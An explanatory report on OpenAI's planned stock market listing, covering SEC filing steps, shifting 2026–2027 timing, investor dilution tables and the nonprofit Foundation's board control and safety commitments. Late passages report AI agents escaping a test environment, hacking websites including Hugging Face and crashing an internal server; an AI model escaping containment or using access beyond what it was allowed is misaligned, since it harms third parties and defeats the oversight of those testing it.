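A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the SEC, usually on a Form S-1. The form contains audited accounts and a prospectus, which describes the business, its owners, its legal disputes and its risks. The company can start with a confidential S-1, which RTTNews describes as a draft submitted privately to the SEC.

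SEC staff read the draft and send back written comments, usually after about a month. They might well ask OpenAI why it leaves some partner sales out of its revenue. The company answers and submits a new draft, often several times. The staff check that the prospectus tells investors what they need to know, not whether the shares are worth buying.

When few comments remain, the company files the S-1 publicly, along with its earlier drafts. It must do this at least 15 days before the roadshow, a series of meetings in which executives present the company to large investors. The banks running the sale collect orders during the roadshow, then agree on a price with the company. The SEC declares the registration effective, and trading usually begins the next morning.

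Anthropic disclosed its confidential filing in early June and published its S-1 almost five months later, on October 26. Its roadshow could therefore start on November 10 at the earliest. Its shares began trading 24 days after the S-1 came out, on November 19.

OpenAI is still in the private stage. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), published on June 8, said that the company had "recently submitted" the form and had not decided on timing. It might be a while, the company wrote, because it wanted to do some things that would probably be easier while it was private. It did not name them. (StorageNewsletter dates the submission to around May 22 and names Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan as the lead banks, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.)

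Outsiders can't tell how many rounds of SEC comments OpenAI has been through, because the agency publishes this correspondence only after a listing. A company also has to avoid promoting its shares before the prospectus is public, so vague answers about timing are normal.

### Was 2026 ever the plan?

In the first detailed report on the listing, Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), sources said Friar had told associates the company was aiming for 2027, though some advisers expected a listing around the end of 2026. OpenAI was considering raising at least $60 billion.

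In January, Fortune (2026) discussed a report that OpenAI might bring the IPO forward to 2026. By June, Reuters had reported that it could come as early as September, according to Konduparty.

OpenAI's leaders apparently disagreed about when to list. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* described Altman as pushing for 2026 and Friar for 2027. In late June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, and Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier one at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Both accounts could be true if Altman wanted to list in 2026 at $1 trillion but preferred waiting to accepting less.

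On August 19 Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that CNBC learned of the remark from two people familiar with it. Friar left open a listing in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", that is, if growth kept speeding up, according to *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026). Growth did keep speeding up until the end of September, but by then Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing.

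On September 11, Altman said of the listing, "I would say not 2026." Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called this the first on-the-record confirmation. Legally, OpenAI could still have listed in 2026. At Anthropic's pace, it could have published its S-1 as late as the first week of December and started trading before the new year, if the SEC had finished its comments.

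If the Reuters sources were right about Friar, the finance chief's own target has not changed since October 2025. Altman, the advisers and the newspapers gave up on the faster schedule.

### Which date stands in December

OpenAI is not known to have publicly named a month, quarter or half of 2027 for its listing. In her November television interview, Friar defended the $1.25 trillion valuation and the demand for AI, while Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke about the listing that month. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) presents Brockman's remarks as a company expectation, but what he said on stage was less definite. Asked whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO the following year, he answered, "I think so," according to 金融界's Chinese translation, which did not commit the company to listing in 2027.

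According to Faisal, the *Financial Times* reported on December 1 that OpenAI had pushed its IPO to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says the company now expects this but names no source, and it probably relied on the same report. "Early 2027" should therefore be treated as a press report rather than a company target, since OpenAI's executives have backed only the year 2027.

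Both articles describe a listing in the first half of 2027 as a delay. It is a delay from the earlier hopes for 2026, but it only narrows the timing Friar gave in August.

The month OpenAI lists determines which accounts investors will see, because SEC rules limit how old a company's figures can be when it sells shares. Until about mid-February 2027, OpenAI could list with accounts that end in September 2026. After that it needs audited accounts for all of 2026, and from about mid-May it must also include the first quarter of 2027.

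This gives OpenAI a reason to list in the spring. At November's pace, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $13 billion, 30% more than in the third quarter. That would look like fast growth, even though growth stopped around the end of September. Quarterly revenue wouldn't show the stall until the first quarter of 2027, when it would again be about $13 billion.

OpenAI could not hide the problem by listing before mid-May, because a prospectus has to describe known trends that matter to investors. But shares would be easier to sell if the quarterly figures in the prospectus were all rising than if the last quarter were flat. If growth returns early in 2027, OpenAI should instead want to wait for the new figures.

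### Altman's reason and other people's explanations

Altman told *Fortune* that an IPO would be "ill-advised" at that moment because of "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI first had to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how companies and governments could cooperate. It would list when the business was ready and the mood in society was right.

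Altman's answer referred to safety in general, and *Fortune* added the specific events. Swarms of AI agents had hacked websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Three days before the interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

Altman's explanation has a reasonable argument behind it. OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and Altman said it had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If a listed company stops training its best model for three months, its share price may fall the same day, and staff who own shares would lose money along with other shareholders. A private company avoids that daily pressure, but OpenAI's private investors have put in more than $180 billion and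 also want a return.

In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepted that the fears were valid but wondered whether a future catastrophe was easier to talk about than present concerns. The dates partly support that suspicion. Bloomberg and the *New York Times* had reported the likely delay eleven weeks before the interview, and Friar had said 2027 three weeks before. The events of September could only have ruled out any remaining chance of a 2026 listing.

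Several other explanations fit the earlier timing better, though nobody at OpenAI has confirmed them. The *New York Times* reported in June that a top consideration was the IPO of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Ma. SpaceX raised $85 billion and its valuation climbed to $1.8 trillion, but its shares soon tumbled, which was discouraging for OpenAI because it wanted a $1 trillion valuation. The war with Iran was also unsettling markets and pushing up oil prices.

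Altman's reported condition hasn't really been met, even though private investors have since accepted a price above $1 trillion. OpenAI has received only $11 billion at that price and would have to sell several times as much stock in an IPO.

OpenAI's finances gave it another reason to wait. IBTimes UK wrote that a 2027 listing would give the company an extra year to close the gap between what it had committed to spend on infrastructure and what it earned. In April, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook had similarly moved his realistic window for the listing from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027. His paper, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's enormous financial obligations.

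Companies can list while losing money. Fortune gave the example of Amazon, which went public in 1997 and stayed unprofitable for years. But Amazon's loss in 1997 was roughly a fifth of its sales, while OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Investors in an OpenAI IPO would have to believe in a much bigger financial improvement than Amazon's investors did.

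Anthropic's plans may have mattered too, since Bloomberg reported in June that OpenAI might list after Anthropic. Friar told staff not to worry about that, because "we are running our own race". IBTimes UK thought a delay would also give OpenAI time to resolve or contain a lawsuit brought by Musk, one of its co-founders, though Altman did not mention the lawsuit in the remarks about the delay that *Fortune* quoted.

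On this evidence, price, markets and finances had probably moved the listing toward 2027 by June. Altman's concern about safety may still have been sincere, and it gave the company another reason not to hurry back to a listing.

### What OpenAI gains by waiting

If revenue grows faster than costs before the listing, OpenAI can show investors a better business. Its adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109% in the third quarter, and another two or three quarters like that would make it much easier to argue that the losses are temporary. But if revenue stays flat and new data centers open as planned, the accounts will look worse in 2027 than they did in September.

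Staying private also lets OpenAI keep control over what it publishes. A listed company has to report its results every quarter, publish audited accounts every year and disclose many important events within four business days. If OpenAI had been listed, its executives would have had to explain the weak autumn to investors, and anyone could have sold the shares. Instead, OpenAI could avoid discussing it until the *Wall Street Journal* obtained the figures, and the shares that fell were mainly those of other companies.

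Going second also has some advantages. OpenAI can read Anthropic's prospectus, see which numbers investors ask about and prepare better answers. It can also drop its plans if AI shares fall sharply, without the embarrassment of withdrawing a public filing.

### What the delay costs

Delaying the IPO means OpenAI has to find money elsewhere. Friar described the IPO to staff as "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion round in March gave the company flexibility on timing. Yet within two months OpenAI was asking private investors for $30 billion more. The IPO Reuters described would have raised at least $60 billion, more than five times what the new round had raised by December.

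According to Dina, CNBC's sources said OpenAI presented the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. "Opportunistic" suggests that OpenAI could have managed without the round. A bridge round attracts investors because they expect to be able to sell fairly soon, so an uncertain listing date makes the shares less valuable even if the company's prospects stay the same.

The lack of public accounts makes this harder. OpenAI's auditors have checked its 2025 figures, and the SEC has a draft of its prospectus, but the public has seen only leaks. According to Landymore, investors told the *Financial Times* they were frustrated by how opaque the finances were. OpenAI may show serious buyers more in private, but a wealthy individual deciding whether to join the round will probably see much less.

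Anthropic listed first, so it got to choose how to present an AI company to the stock market. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar in *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the first company "gets to define 'the playing field'". The second has to use the same measures or explain why it is different. This will affect how OpenAI presents its revenue, which it reports net while Anthropic reports gross. OpenAI's roadshow presenters will have to explain the accounting before they discuss the business.

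SoftBank and OpenAI's staff are also waiting for the listing. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shares fell by as much as 13% when news of the possible delay came out in June. OpenAI's staff receive much of their pay in shares, which they can't yet sell on an exchange. In August, OpenAI bought back staff shares for nearly two thirds of the amount the new round had raised by November. After an IPO, other investors would buy such shares, and OpenAI would keep its cash.

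OpenAI can't stay private indefinitely in any case. Fortune reported that Altman told an interviewer it was "wonderful to be a private company", but that OpenAI needed lots of capital and would eventually "cross all of the shareholder limits". Under US law, a company of this size must start publishing accounts once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the tests for wealthy or professional investors. Staff who received their shares as pay don't count. A fund that pools many clients' money normally counts as one shareholder, so a private company can sell shares to thousands of people through banks, though staying under the limits takes more care with each sale to individuals.

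### If the listing values OpenAI below $1.25 trillion

If OpenAI lists at a lower price than investors in the bridge round paid, they normally get no refund and keep the same number of shares. They would be entitled to extra shares only if OpenAI had given them an IPO guarantee, and it has not disclosed whether it did.

The table shows what $100 invested in March and $100 invested in the new round would be worth at different listing valuations, before counting money raised in the IPO. It assumes that the round stops at $11 billion and that OpenAI issues no other shares.

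| Valuation at listing | $100 invested in March | $100 invested in the new round |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $175 | $119 |
| $1.25 trillion | $145 | $99 |
| $1 trillion | $116 | $79 |
| $852 billion | $99 | $68 |

(The new investors end up with $99 at $1.25 trillion because that valuation now covers slightly more shares than it did before the round.)

If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, the valuation Altman reportedly wanted in June, the March investors would still make a profit, while the new investors would lose about a fifth of their money. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether to list in a weak market. But many of the known investors in the new round also bought in March, and most of them probably have far more money in the older shares. They might accept a loss on the new shares to be able to sell.

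Investors in the round could not sell on the first day. Banks usually require existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a period after the IPO, commonly about 180 days. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, someone who invested in November 2026 would have to wait until December 2027 to sell. By then OpenAI would have published two or three quarterly reports, and the share price could be well above or below the listing price.

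## Who controls OpenAI as outside investment grows

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, probably owns less than a quarter of OpenAI, but it holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the whole board. Each funding round reduces the Foundation's percentage but not this power, so investors can't choose directors however much of the company they buy. It is less certain that the Foundation would use this power against the company's financial interest.

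### The structure adopted in October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary. Its first plan to reorganize the subsidiary would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They had a say because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

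The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public mission and consider more than its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the October 2025 stakes as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion.

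The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times its October 2025 level after 15 years. The number of extra shares grows with the price. The warrant dilutes nobody today. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, the share price is only about 2.1 times its October 2025 level, because part of the rise in valuation came from issuing new shares. A tenfold increase would mean a valuation of almost $5.9 trillion at the current number of shares.

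### How far the stakes have fallen

The table starts with the 2025 percentages and dilutes everyone's stake equally. It counts all $122 billion of the March round as paid and leaves out the warrant and any new shares for staff.

| Owner | October 2025 | After the March round | After the first $11 billion | If the new round reaches $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 21.9% |
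| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Staff and other earlier investors | 47% | 40.3% | 39.9% | 39.6% |
| March investors | – | 14.3% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Investors in the new round | – | – | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The March round reduces the Foundation's stake by almost four percentage points, and the new round has reduced it by about 0.2 points so far. The Foundation's shares would still be worth about $278 billion at the new price, more than twice their value in October 2025.

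Microsoft's latest reported stake, in its annual report for the year to June 30, 2026, is about 25%, which is higher than in the table. Amazon's conditional $35 billion explains part of the difference, since Microsoft would own 24.1% without that money. Microsoft also bought some shares in the March round. If the Foundation's stake shrank at the same rate as Microsoft's, the Foundation held about 24% in the summer.

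The newest figures are for the end of 2025, when the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares (presumably the warrant), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The *New York Times* reported the $167 billion total on December 1, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

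(OpenAI describes all its shareholders as owning the same type of traditional stock. Microsoft's accounts say that its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage, so the shares may not all be alike.)

### Why control does not fall with ownership

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its special Class N shares. It would still appoint every director if later funding rounds cut its stake to 5%.

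The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. An investor with $10 billion therefore can't get such a vote from OpenAI's management alone. (The word "sole" covers appointing directors but not removing them, so other shareholders may have some power to remove one. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.)

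The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's control over the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. When the company asks the Foundation for permission, most of the people deciding have already considered the question as company directors. These directors could even give up the Foundation's Class N shares, since the California agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

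Investors can also influence a company without voting. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The board had the legal power to keep him out, but using it might have destroyed the company. Microsoft also has influence as a supplier. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its last fiscal year, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of June.

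### The attorneys general's conditions

Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The most important is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the agreement with California, the committee is also to have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, secured by a separate contract. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he attends as an observer.

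Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, checked OpenAI's compliance in September. It judged OpenAI more strictly than OpenAI would judge itself, but credited the company where it found evidence of compliance.

| Commitment | The coalition's finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the company's board | compliant |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | potentially noncompliant |
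| Committee can halt releases | compliant |
| Company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | potentially noncompliant |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board by late October | not yet met |
| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | not yet published |

OpenAI has since met the deadline for a second separate director. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, because it followed an uproar over safety. It may have been, but Christiano is an awkward choice for a company that wants a compliant committee. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he had warned that the industry, including OpenAI,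 was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The committee has strong legal powers but appears to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff. OpenAI also has not published how it defines a "safety and security" decision. If the company treats the choice between an October and a December launch as purely commercial, the directors may consider revenue when choosing.

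### Would the conditions survive a listing?

On paper, the Foundation's powers would survive an IPO. The California agreement has no clause that ends it when OpenAI goes public, and it can end only if both sides agree in writing. IPO investors would own part of a company whose directors the Foundation still appoints. This would not be unusual, since founders of listed companies often keep control through special shares.

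In practice, control of OpenAI is less certain, because companies often rearrange their share classes before an IPO. A change that weakened the Class N shares would need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to give California at least 21 days' notice. That notice gives the attorney general time to investigate but no explicit veto. The attorneys general can go to court over a dispute, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

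In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would continue after an IPO. Less was known about the contractual rights because OpenAI had not made the contract public. The prospectus should show whether both will continue.

### The argument that fundraising weakens safety

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared OpenAI with Anthropic and Google, which have different legal structures, and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. AI companies need ever more capital to train and run their models, so they have to satisfy the people who provide it. Because all three companies face expensive competition, the comparison can't show what the same legal structures would do under less financial pressure.

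If safety reviews delayed all of OpenAI's planned growth by one month, its 2027 revenue would be about $11 billion below forecast, as much as the new round had raised by November. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because not all growth depends on new models.

Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives OpenAI a more direct incentive not to pause training. If OpenAI needs a more capable model to reach the technological milestone that would release the money, any pause may delay the payment.

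Some directors may also have personal reasons to favor growth. *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. One of them, the chip company Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. Another director, Adam D'Angelo, also owned Cerebras shares. These holdings make it harder to rely on the directors' independence, though they don't prove that either director put money before safety.

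Journalists and campaigners suspected this before the restructuring was complete. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* cited a 2025 letter from the company's lawyers as evidence that OpenAI feared anything that would slow its fundraising. That is one journalist's interpretation of a letter written to defend the restructuring, and a company can worry about fundraising without neglecting safety.

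### The argument that the structure protects safety

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman in May 2026 weakens that claim. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested two delays of model releases and had caused others by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. It is unclear which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have done OpenAI little harm.

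OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models during the funding talks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and began after a research model gained limited internet access. Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion asking price on September 30, while the pause was still in effect. Stopping its most valuable research at that moment suggests that OpenAI was not willing to sacrifice every safety measure for the round.

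But stopping probably helped the fundraising too. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and California was investigating. Another serious incident would have frightened investors much more than an 11-day pause. OpenAI showed that it will accept a short interruption, which is easier than withholding a finished model that customers want to buy.

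According to the Not For Private Gain coalition, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Commercial pressure could explain these decisions, but so could a misjudgment by people who did not understand what the agents were doing. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

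*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI told Axios in November that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The warning was inconvenient because OpenAI was still seeking investors for the round. Actually delaying a model would be stronger evidence than warning of a possible delay.

No source shows that this round changed a safety decision, either by speeding up a release or preventing a pause. The summer's failures came before the funding talks began in September, and no report on the round describes an investor asking for a faster release.

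The new money could reduce the pressure for a while, because a company with plenty of cash can afford to hold back a model. But investors who bought in at a $1.25 trillion valuation want the company to be worth more than that when it goes public. If revenue stays flat through 2027 and cash runs short, the committee may have to decide whether to block a release whose revenue OpenAI needs to pay its bills.
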